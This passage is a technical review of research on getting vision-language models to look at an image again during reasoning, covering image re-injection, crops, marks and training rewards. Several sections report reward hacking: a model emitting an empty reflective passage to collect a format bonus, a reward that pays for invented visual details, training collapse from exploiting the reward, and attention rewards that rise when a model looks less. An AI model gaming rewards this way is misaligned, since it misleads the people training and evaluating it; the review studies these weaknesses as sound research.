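With the generic cue, the model did worse on two of the four benchmarks than with no second look, even though it received the whole image again. In one example, it had correctly worked out that removing all the small yellow cylinders and small blue spheres from a scene would leave nine objects. After the generic cue, it counted again, decided that a cyan cylinder might look yellow because of the lighting, and changed its answer to eight. With a cue about the blue sphere's material and the presence of yellow objects, it confirmed nine.

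This model was trained with specific cues, so a generic one was unfamiliar, and the drop on MathVista is small, at about eight questions in 1,000. The result therefore doesn't show that generic requests are harmful in general. Cues from the 72B model could help partly because that model reads the image better and its cues hint at the right answer. But the smaller model's own cues recovered 79% to 90% of the gain from the 72B model's cues, so most of the benefit didn't require outside help.

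Looking again too often also did harm. When the researchers rewarded second looks more heavily, the model took one on 74% of MathVista questions and scored 67.7, below the original model. They report that 5.3% of answers went from wrong to right and 5.8% from right to wrong, compared with 5.4% and 1.6% under the reward they chose. These percentages seem to count changes from the original model's answers rather than from one round to the next, because they imply a starting accuracy of exactly 68.2% in all seven settings.

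Peng and colleagues also measured how widely attention spread over the image. The spread narrowed during the first round in 98.0% of 2,510 responses and widened after re-injection in 94.4%. They rightly treat this as a clue to the mechanism rather than a measure of grounding, since a model that has found the right label should also attend to a narrow area.

### New video frames and a cleaner history

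A model that receives the image again still has its old mistake in the context. Zhu and colleagues tried to address both problems with Active Visual-Context Refinement, which requires no training. They tested it on the video questions with planted errors. When the model is uncertain, it can stop and give a start and end time, and the software supplies the frames from that interval. If the times aren't valid, the model gets the whole video. After a correction, the model condenses its history into a short factual summary. The method also checks for contradictions between the reasoning and the answer, and restarts the whole process if it finds one.

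The table shows how often the models explicitly rejected a false entity, followed by their accuracy.

| Version | Keye-Preview-8B, error in step 1 | Keye-Preview-8B, error in step 2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, error in step 1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, error in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29%, 47% | 19%, 44% | 31%, 36% | 25%, 41% |
| Without new frames | 4%, 37% | 2%, 36% | 0%, 28% | 0%, 34% |
| Without folding | 22%, 44% | 15%, 40% | 24%, 32% | 21%, 41% |

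The new frames accounted for most of the effect. Without them, explicit rejections almost disappeared, as they had when the researchers only told the models to check. Leaving out the folding lowered the rate by 4 to 7 percentage points, a difference too small to be certain of with 100 clips.

Removing false text may still matter, since deleting the old evidence had a large effect in Fan and colleagues' swap experiments. But folding is a much weaker intervention. It happens only after the model has corrected itself, so it can't help the model notice the mistake. It may also leave the false text in place. The paper's introduction describes folding as removing that text, but the method section describes adding the summary to a history that still contains it.

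Even with the full method, between 51% and 70% of the responses accepted the false detail, made up support for it or wavered. Many of these models evidently didn't request the right frames, or didn't base their answers on what the frames showed.

### Marking, cropping and zooming

A magnified crop can recover a detail that the first encoding lost, which a second copy of the whole image cannot do. A mark drawn on the image can direct the model to the right place, though it adds no detail.

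#### Marks on the image

*Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRROR, a method that marks the image. The model answers, identifies something uncertain in its answer, and requests a mark such as a red point. A separate model, Molmo-7B, finds where the mark should go, and software draws it. The model then answers again with the marked image and can repeat the process until it accepts its answer.

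Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 24,000 examples raised its score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, from 56.6 to 66.7. Giving the untrained model the marking tool raised its score only to 57.9, and showing it a few examples of the full procedure raised it to 57.1. The trained model scored 59.9 with neither marks nor repeated checking, and 62.7 with marks but no repetition. The study didn't test repeated checking without marks, so it can't separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of another attempt.

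The trained model looked at the image again on 19.8% of the questions. In these cases, it corrected a wrong answer 69.0% of the time and changed a correct answer to a wrong one 3.5% of the time. The untrained model, following the same procedure on the same questions, corrected a wrong answer 28.5% of the time and changed a correct one to a wrong one 15.0% of the time.

This high success rate raises doubts about the first answers. The corrections would add about 13 points to the overall score, so the first answers would have scored only about 54, less than the untrained model. This estimate is rough because MM-Vet gives partial credit. MIRROR may have learned to make some of the mistakes it later fixes, because each multi-turn training example began with a flawed answer and the training taught the model to reproduce that answer as well as the correction.

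#### Crops in commercial and open models

OpenAI's o3 popularized cropping and zooming during reasoning, according to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026). The crops are a form of image re-injection because their tokens join the ongoing reasoning and can guide its later steps (*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, 2025).

Newer commercial models can also use altered images. In examples from *See2Think* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the parallel branches of an electrical circuit highlighted before it compared resistances, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had a woman and her laptop marked before it identified what she was doing. The paper presents these as successful examples, so they don't show how often the models use such images.

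*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often crops matter by secretly replacing them. Whenever a model tried to crop the image, the software returned a region of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. This is close to the control missing from the tests of Qwen Look Again and ReGround, because the model still gets extra visual tokens, but not from the region it selected. The table gives accuracy on V\*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs.

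| Model | No crops | Requested crops | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes did equally well whatever crops it received. Thyme kept two points of its three-point improvement when given the wrong crops, so most of its gain didn't come from what the crops showed.

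Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3, by contrast, often noticed that the crop did not match their request and kept asking for others until they reached the limit on requests. This accounts for part of their very low scores, but they still did much worse than with the right crops when the researchers made them answer at the limit. Models in Qwen3-VL-8B's family seldom noticed a swapped image after writing that they would check, but a wrong crop should be easier to notice because it arrives right after a request that names what it should contain.

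Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of each crop by comparing the probabilities of the correct option and the most likely wrong option, both after the real crop and after an incorrect crop. In four models, between 35% and 73% of responses on V\* fell into a category they call "calling without looking", in which the crop contributed nothing to the answer. The name is too harsh, because the category includes cases in which the model already gave the correct answer a very high probability. A crop can't raise that probability much, and the model may well have looked at it and had its answer confirmed. Still, in the three models that improved, most of the gain in accuracy came from the 21% to 45% of responses that used crops effectively. The study covered only open models, because commercial interfaces don't let researchers replace the crops.

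### Costs in time and context

Every re-injected image lengthens the context, and the model usually writes more after seeing it. These figures come from different hardware and different questions, so only the changes within each row are meaningful:

| Method | Time per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Image and question repeated in the prompt | Changed by at most 0.16 s on average in each model family | Input roughly doubles |
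| Qwen Look Again, full copy | 8.68 s → 22.33 s | 269 → 1,811 in the response |
| ReGround | 0.79 s → 1.39 s | 1,163 → 1,889 in total |
| MIRROR | 2.81 s → 3.73 s | 86 → 113, apparently without the images |

Most of Qwen Look Again's extra time comes from writing longer responses. The version with reflective words alone took 17.52 seconds, so the copies added less than five seconds. ReGround saves time by taking a second look only when the model triggers one. Its responses averaged 0.95 seconds without a second look and 2.31 seconds with one. MIRROR also needs a second model with 7 billion parameters to place its marks.

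Peng and colleagues note that the overhead of re-injection grows roughly in proportion to the number of images, so it is large for long videos. Lowering the resolution may be a better way to save tokens than leaving out parts of the picture, because a smaller copy still shows the whole scene. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the repeated image in the prompt to a half or a quarter of its tokens, the models ran faster and accuracy rose slightly. In Qwen Look Again, routing a quarter of the tokens lowered accuracy.

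## Training models to look again

Re-injection lengthens the context each time, and it leaves open whether the model could have managed with the visual tokens it already had. Several groups have instead tried to train models to return to those tokens without re-injection. If such training works, the usual failure to look again comes from how models learn rather than from their architecture, because the trained model keeps the same layers and still encodes the image only once. Nearly all of this work starts from the 3- or 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

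### What a prompt can already do

Before training anything, Yang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Look-Back*, tested a prompt that encouraged Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a marked passage during its reasoning, checking its response against the image. The model wrote the passage on 62% of questions across five mathematics benchmarks, and its average accuracy rose from 48.3% with an ordinary prompt to 50.3%. On the questions where it wrote the passage, its accuracy was 3.3 points higher than on the same questions with the ordinary prompt. Those questions account for essentially the whole gain, since 62% of 3.3 is about 2 points.

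In Yang and colleagues' example, visual attention rises sharply when the passage begins. It centers on a yellow bus as the model writes "yellow" and on a gold car as it writes "car". The software did not supply the image again, so the architecture allows attention to return to the right patches late in the output. This agrees with the swap tests, in which the instruct models often used the new image when a user asked them to look.

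The experiment has no control in which the model writes a passage of the same length checking its algebra, so looking at the image may not account for the full 2 points. The prompt also told the model to look again. A model needs to learn to do this without being told, and when there is something to find.

### Examples to imitate

Most of these methods begin by training the model to imitate examples of looking back at the image, and they differ in where those examples come from. Yang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each question 12 times and chose difficult questions on which its answers varied. They then gave OpenAI's o4-mini the image, the response and the correct answer, and had it insert a passage that looks back at the image. The passage either confirmed a correct response against the image or corrected a wrong one. It comes in the middle of the reasoning in one set of examples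 and after a first solution in the other.

Imitating either set of examples lowered the average of the model's mathematics and perception scores from 61.8 to about 58.5, and the average recovered only after reinforcement learning. An earlier attempt, in which GPT-4o also wrote the reasoning, had lowered performance too.

Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Again, Think Slowly*, had much more success with imitation. They wanted to avoid traces that a text-only model writes from a single description of the image, so they used two models to build the examples for their own model, Reflection-V. QwQ-32B, a text-only reasoning model, generated questions about the image, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered them from the image, and QwQ-32B then tried to solve the original problem. If the solution was wrong, they discarded it and began another round of questions. They kept only the cases that needed more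 than one round, and had the language model rewrite each as a single continuous train of thought.

The resulting traces contain visual facts that first appear halfway through. A model learning to predict such a trace can't copy these facts from the earlier text, so it has to get them from the image at that point. When Jian and colleagues replaced these traces with ones written from captions, the 7B model's scores on five benchmarks fell by 2.9 to 4.8 points. They conclude that the gain comes from the pattern of repeated looking rather than from copying larger models. The comparison doesn't fully separate these explanations. In the conversations, a 72B model examined each picture several times with a specific question in mind, so it probably supplied more accurate detail than a caption would.

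*Visual Re-Examination*, the method in *Reflect to Inform*, does not use stronger teacher models at this stage. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers each question eight times. It then receives the image and the visual part of its own reasoning, and writes a reflection on that reasoning. If all eight answers were right, the model is prompted to add supporting detail. If only some were right, it is prompted to recheck the right ones and find the error in the wrong ones. Questions it never answered correctly are saved for a later stage, when the improved model tries them again.

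The paper says it keeps only reflections that add information, but it requires new detail only in the prompts. The only filter it describes for this first training set is a correct final answer. Imitation training raised accuracy from 76.4% to 80.1% on V\*, which tests small details in large photographs, but only from 49.2% to 49.6% on MathVerse.

### Rewarding the reflective passage

After imitation comes reinforcement learning, in which the choice of reward decides what the model has a reason to do. Look-Back changes the usual reward very little:

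reward = accuracy + 0.1 · format

The accuracy term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The format term is 1 if the response contains a passage of looking back, 0.667 if it has ordinary reasoning without one, and 0 otherwise. The passage therefore adds only 0.033 to the reward. However, the algorithm rescales the differences between responses to the same question, so when all the responses are right, or all are wrong, even this small bonus makes training favour the ones with the passage.

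| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mathematics (five benchmarks) | Perception (three benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.5 | 74.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 53.9 | 77.5 |
| Look-Back, passage during the reasoning | 55.5 | 79.6 |
| Look-Back, passage after a first solution | 56.4 | 78.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced about 70% of the total improvement. The rest, between 0.8 and 2.5 points, came with the passage. Yang and colleagues suggest that an early check helps perception because it confirms details before the model builds on them, and that a late check suits mathematics because it doesn't interrupt the argument.

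This reward doesn't depend on what the passage contains. When the researchers tried the method on the older Qwen2-VL, the model learned to open the passage and immediately close it, earning the bonus without writing anything inside. They think this model lacked the ability to reflect on images, while Qwen2.5-VL had it from earlier training. A passage that only repeats the earlier reading would earn the same bonus and be harder to notice than an empty one.

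*Reflect to Inform* tries to close this gap by rewarding what the reflection adds. Apart from penalties for bad formatting, its reward is

reward = 0.6 · accuracy + 0.4 · reflection

The reflection term is 1 if a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, finds at least one reflection that re-inspects the image and draws something new and relevant from it. The judge is a text-only model and is told in its instructions that it cannot see the image, so it can tell whether a reflection reads like a second look but cannot check whether the new detail is in the image. A wrong answer with a convincing invented detail earns 0.4, two-thirds of what a right answer earns without an approved reflection.

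The paper's examples show how hard it is to judge from text whether a model has looked at the image again. In one, the model makes a real visual correction. It first counts one figure in a small oil painting on a playroom wall, then finds that the figure is holding a child and changes its answer to two. In another, asked which year on a chart had the highest average wage, the model lists the wages, picks 2019, and then writes that "upon re-examining the image" it has noticed that 2019 was slightly higher than 2018. It did not need the image to compare them because it had already written down the numbers.

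A third example concerns a circle in which a chord of length 10 faces an angle of 45° on the circumference. The model gets the diameter wrong, writes that it will look again, calculates 10, and then gives the actual length as 10√2, which happens to be correct. The paper labels this answer as forced. After a final round of imitation training, the model instead finds that two radii of 5 and a chord of 10 cannot form a right-angled triangle. This is a good correction, but it only checks arithmetic on numbers given in the question.

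To show that the reflections contain new visual evidence, the paper measures how unpredictable their words are. The average unpredictability was 1.08 for Visual Re-Examination and 0.66 for Look-Back. An invented detail is unpredictable too, so this measure doesn't distinguish evidence from error. A better measure would compare how predictable the same words are with and without the image.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on V\* further, to 83.8%, and on MathVerse to 52.5%. The paper credits the reflection reward but includes no comparison with a model trained without it. The training questions included about 20,000 from the data set that accompanies V\*, so practice on similar questions could explain part of the gain on V\*. Performance peaked after about 100 training steps and collapsed after 150, which the paper attributes to the model exploiting the reward.

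### Rewarding attention

A reward based on the model's internal weights doesn't need a judge. Reflection-V's compares visual attention in the two halves of a response:

attention reward = (visual attention in the second half) ÷ (visual attention in the first half)

Jian and colleagues give the visual attention reward only when the answer is correct. They multiply it by 0.5 and add it to the accuracy reward and a small format reward. If visual attention averages 0.10 in the first half and 0.04 in the second, the ratio is 0.4 and a correct answer earns an extra 0.2.

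They tested the data and the reward separately. These are averages over five benchmarks for the 7B model:

| | Without the attention reward | With the attention reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without the conversation-based traces | 51.8 | 52.6 |
| With the conversation-based traces | 55.2 | 56.4 |

The traces added more than three times as much as the reward. The reward helped slightly more when the model had learned from the traces first, and Jian and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the traces how to raise its attention. Reflection-V also scored higher than its base model on HallusionBench, 53.9 against 49.5, while three other reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 scored below the base model.

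Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, use three rewards along the trace in addition to accuracy. They had Qwen-VL-Max list keywords for what each training image shows and draw boxes around the evidence for the answer, and people then checked both. The rewards are:

- **Vocabulary:** the share of the keywords that the response mentions, with more credit for a keyword whose last mention comes late.
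- **Memory:** 1 + (visual attention at the end − visual attention at the start).
- **Key regions:** the fraction of visual attention that falls inside the boxes, averaged over the response with more weight on later tokens.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 52.4 before training, 54.8 after training on accuracy alone, and 57.6 after training with all three extra rewards. Leaving out the key-region reward lowered the average by 2.0 points, the vocabulary reward by 1.7, and the memory reward by 1.1. This suggests that where the model looked mattered more than how much attention it kept on the image overall. Attention to the image still fell over the reasoning trace, but more slowly.

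Chen and colleagues' largest reported gain is 13.6 points on MathVista, measured from a score of 51.9 for the untrained 3B model. Jian and colleagues list 62.3 for the same model, which would reduce the gain to about 3 points. A more reliable comparison is with accuracy-only training, which by itself added 8.3 of the 13.6 points.

Visually-Guided Policy Optimization, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses similarity instead of attention: it treats a generated token as visually focused if its internal vector is similar to the average vector of the visual tokens. It then multiplies the credit or blame a response gets for its answer by two factors, one for the token and one for the whole response. These factors are never negative, so looking at the image can't turn a wrong answer into a rewarded one. But the factor for the whole response adds up the tokens' scores without dividing by length,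 so it tends to favour longer responses.

The method gives visually focused tokens extra weight in the second half of a response. It averaged 65.3 over ten benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for similar training without the visual factors. Applying the extra weight throughout the response lowered the average to 53.5. Wang and colleagues think extra visual emphasis early on distracts the model from the question. They acknowledge that a final step of pure calculation may not need the image.

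### How attention can rise without better use of the image

These rewards don't act on the attention weights directly, so a model can raise its score by changing the text it writes, without checking anything. It might describe the objects again near the end, because words for visible things tend to attract visual attention, or it might stop sooner, before visual attention falls.

Another, simpler weakness of Reflection-V's ratio is that it can rise when the model looks at the image less. If the model in the example above lowers its attention in the first half from 0.10 to 0.05 and leaves the second half at 0.04, the ratio doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and so does the bonus. Remember-R1's memory reward has the same weakness, since it also rises when attention at the start falls.

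Even if the attention weights change, they may change only where it makes no difference, such as on patches of blank background. Reflection-V and Remember-R1 both measure attention only in the model's last layer, where little computation remains to use what an attention head retrieves. Jian and colleagues chose that layer because visual attention was strongest there, but that doesn't establish that the model gets its information from the image in that layer.

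*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for the fraction of attention on non-white pixels. This excludes blank paper but counts attention to any line or letter, even one irrelevant to the question. Remember-R1's boxes are a better target, but an attention head can attend to the 50° label while the rest of the model keeps using the 60° in its text.

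Reflection-V gives its attention reward only when the answer is correct, which limits the damage but doesn't require that the attention contributed to the answer. Remember-R1 has no such condition and weights its four rewards equally. If the memory rewards are equal, a wrong answer that scores 0.9 for vocabulary and 0.7 for key regions would get a higher total than a right answer that scores 0.3 and 0.2, because the other three rewards add up to 1.6 for the wrong answer and 1.5 for the right one, including 1 point for correctness. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, describes the more general danger that training can raise the reward while the reasoning becomes less faithful to the image.

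Tian and colleagues made the one direct comparison between rewarding a model for attending to the image and rewarding it for using that attention. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B for its overall share of visual attention, it averaged 51.8 on six benchmarks, against 51.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their other reward, for correctly judging true and false claims inserted into the model's reasoning, raised the average to 56.0. This reward gave more weight to claims inserted late in the reasoning.

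The kind of claim made a large difference, and the gain was largest when the model could not earn the reward from text. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 questions, the average was 49.0 without claims and 52.5 with visual claims independent of the question. It was only 50.6 with claims related to the question, probably because the model could often judge them from its own reasoning, and 49.8 with claims that relied more on outside knowledge than on visual detail. After this training, low-resolution copies of the image and sentences about looking changed the model's average by 0.2 points or less.

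*Faithful-MR1* (2026) combines the two ideas. It hides the part of the image that contains the evidence and finds the words in a response whose probabilities change. It then rewards correct responses that attend to the image more at those words than at others. This ties the reward to words that the image affects, but a model could still increase the difference by attending to the image less at the other words.

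### Rewarding recovery from errors

A model that learns by imitation to correct mistakes may also learn to make them, as MIRROR seems to have done. Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026) designed VRRL, the method in *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, to prevent this. Unlike the other methods in this section, VRRL gives the model a new image after every attempt. It therefore can't show that a model can return to its original visual tokens, but it does show how training can help a model benefit from a second look.

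In one task, the model has to point to an item in a table or chart. The software puts a red dot there and returns a crop around the dot. The model can then try again or stop. In the other task, the model plans a route through a maze and receives the map with its route drawn in red.

VRRL makes three changes to ordinary reinforcement learning. It picks a random turn in each response and trains only on what follows, so the model learns to continue from a mistake without learning to make it. It saves failed attempts and has the model resume them from just before the end. It also gives partial credit when a later attempt comes closer to the target.

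The researchers trained the models on small tables, with questions about row and column headers, and on mazes up to five squares wide. These are their accuracies on unfamiliar material:

| Model and task | One attempt, ordinary reinforcement learning | Several attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning | VRRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, larger tables | 89.6% | 91.4% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, cells inside tables | 68.3% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
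| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, bar charts | 38.6% | 46.8% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scatter plots | 84.3% | 86.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, 6×6 mazes | 62.4% | 61.6% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, 7×7 mazes | 5.6% | 10.4% | 39.2% |

Without training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B often failed to use the feedback. On the small tables, 58% of its traces repeated the earlier prediction even though the crop showed where the red dot had landed. Adding a new image to the context is evidently not enough if the model hasn't learned to use it.

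The models had learned by imitation to make several attempts at each maze, but after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer, they always stopped after the first. With VRRL, later attempts raised accuracy on the unfamiliar mazes by 13.6 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and by 23.0 in Qwen3-VL-4B. These gains are better evidence of useful reflection than a higher final score, because they measure the change from each model's first answer to its last.

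In one partial version, Tang and colleagues used only the saved failures. The 3B model stopped making second attempts at pointing, yet its average on unfamiliar tables and charts rose from 40.0% to 42.6% because practice on difficult cases had improved its first attempt. A method designed to teach reflection can therefore raise accuracy even if the model no longer reflects.

### Attention, accuracy and dependence compared

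Each accuracy gain below compares a method with the most similar training that lacks the method's own reward or data. The benchmarks differ, so the gains can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it rewards besides a correct answer | Visual attention | Gain in accuracy | Dependence on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-Back | A marked passage | Rises in the passage, in selected examples | 1.6 to 1.9 points | Not tested |
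| Reflection-V | Late attention relative to early attention | Falls more slowly | 4.6 points, of which 1.2 from the reward | Next word depends on the image for longer |
| Visual Re-Examination | New visual detail, according to a text-only judge | Rises in the reflection | No comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning | Not tested |
| VRRL | Progress toward the target | Not reported | 5.2 points on unfamiliar tables and charts (7B) | Later attempts help, but no test with false feedback |
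| Remember-R1 | Keywords, lasting attention, attention to key regions | Falls more slowly | 2.8 points (3B) | Not tested |
| Visually-Guided Policy Optimization | More credit for visually focused tokens | Higher throughout | 3.1 points (7B) | Not tested |

Reflection-V comes closest to a test of dependence. At different points in a response, Jian and colleagues removed the visual tokens and measured how much the model's prediction of the next word changed. If p and q are the probabilities of the possible next words with and without the image, the measure is

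distance = √( ½ · Σ (√p − √q)² )

which is 0 if removing the image makes no difference and 1 if the two predictions have nothing in common. The distance fell quickly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and faster still in OpenVLThinker-7B, a reasoning model trained from it. It fell much more slowly in Reflection-V.

This measure improves on attention weights because it captures an effect on what the model writes. But the effect is on the next word, not the answer, so a model that keeps describing the picture will score high even if it draws its conclusion from its earlier text. Jian and colleagues also point out that the upper edge of the confidence band hardly declines, and argue from this that Reflection-V depends on the image as much during a late reflection as at the start. But a confidence band also widens when fewer responses are long enough to measure. To support the claim, they would need to measure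 the distance at the reflective statements.

None of the papers on these six methods reports a test that swaps the image or plants errors in the reasoning, and the 15 models that Shi and colleagues tested include none trained with these methods. The nearest equivalents are part of the training. VRRL has models continue from their own saved failures, but with a new image that marks the mistake. Tian and colleagues' model still judged claims about the image well late in its reasoning, but it had been trained on that task and the claims were supplied to it, so it may not question a false statement of its own.

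A swap test would be the obvious next step, since Shi and colleagues have released their image pairs and code. They suggest rewarding visual attention, which had barely helped when Tian and colleagues tried it, and training models to detect when their reasoning no longer fits the image. Of the models they tested, VL-Rethinker-7B comes closest to this kind of training. It was forced to rethink its answers during training, but not rewarded for using the image. It was more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B when shown the replacement image from the start, but slightly less accurate after a swap.
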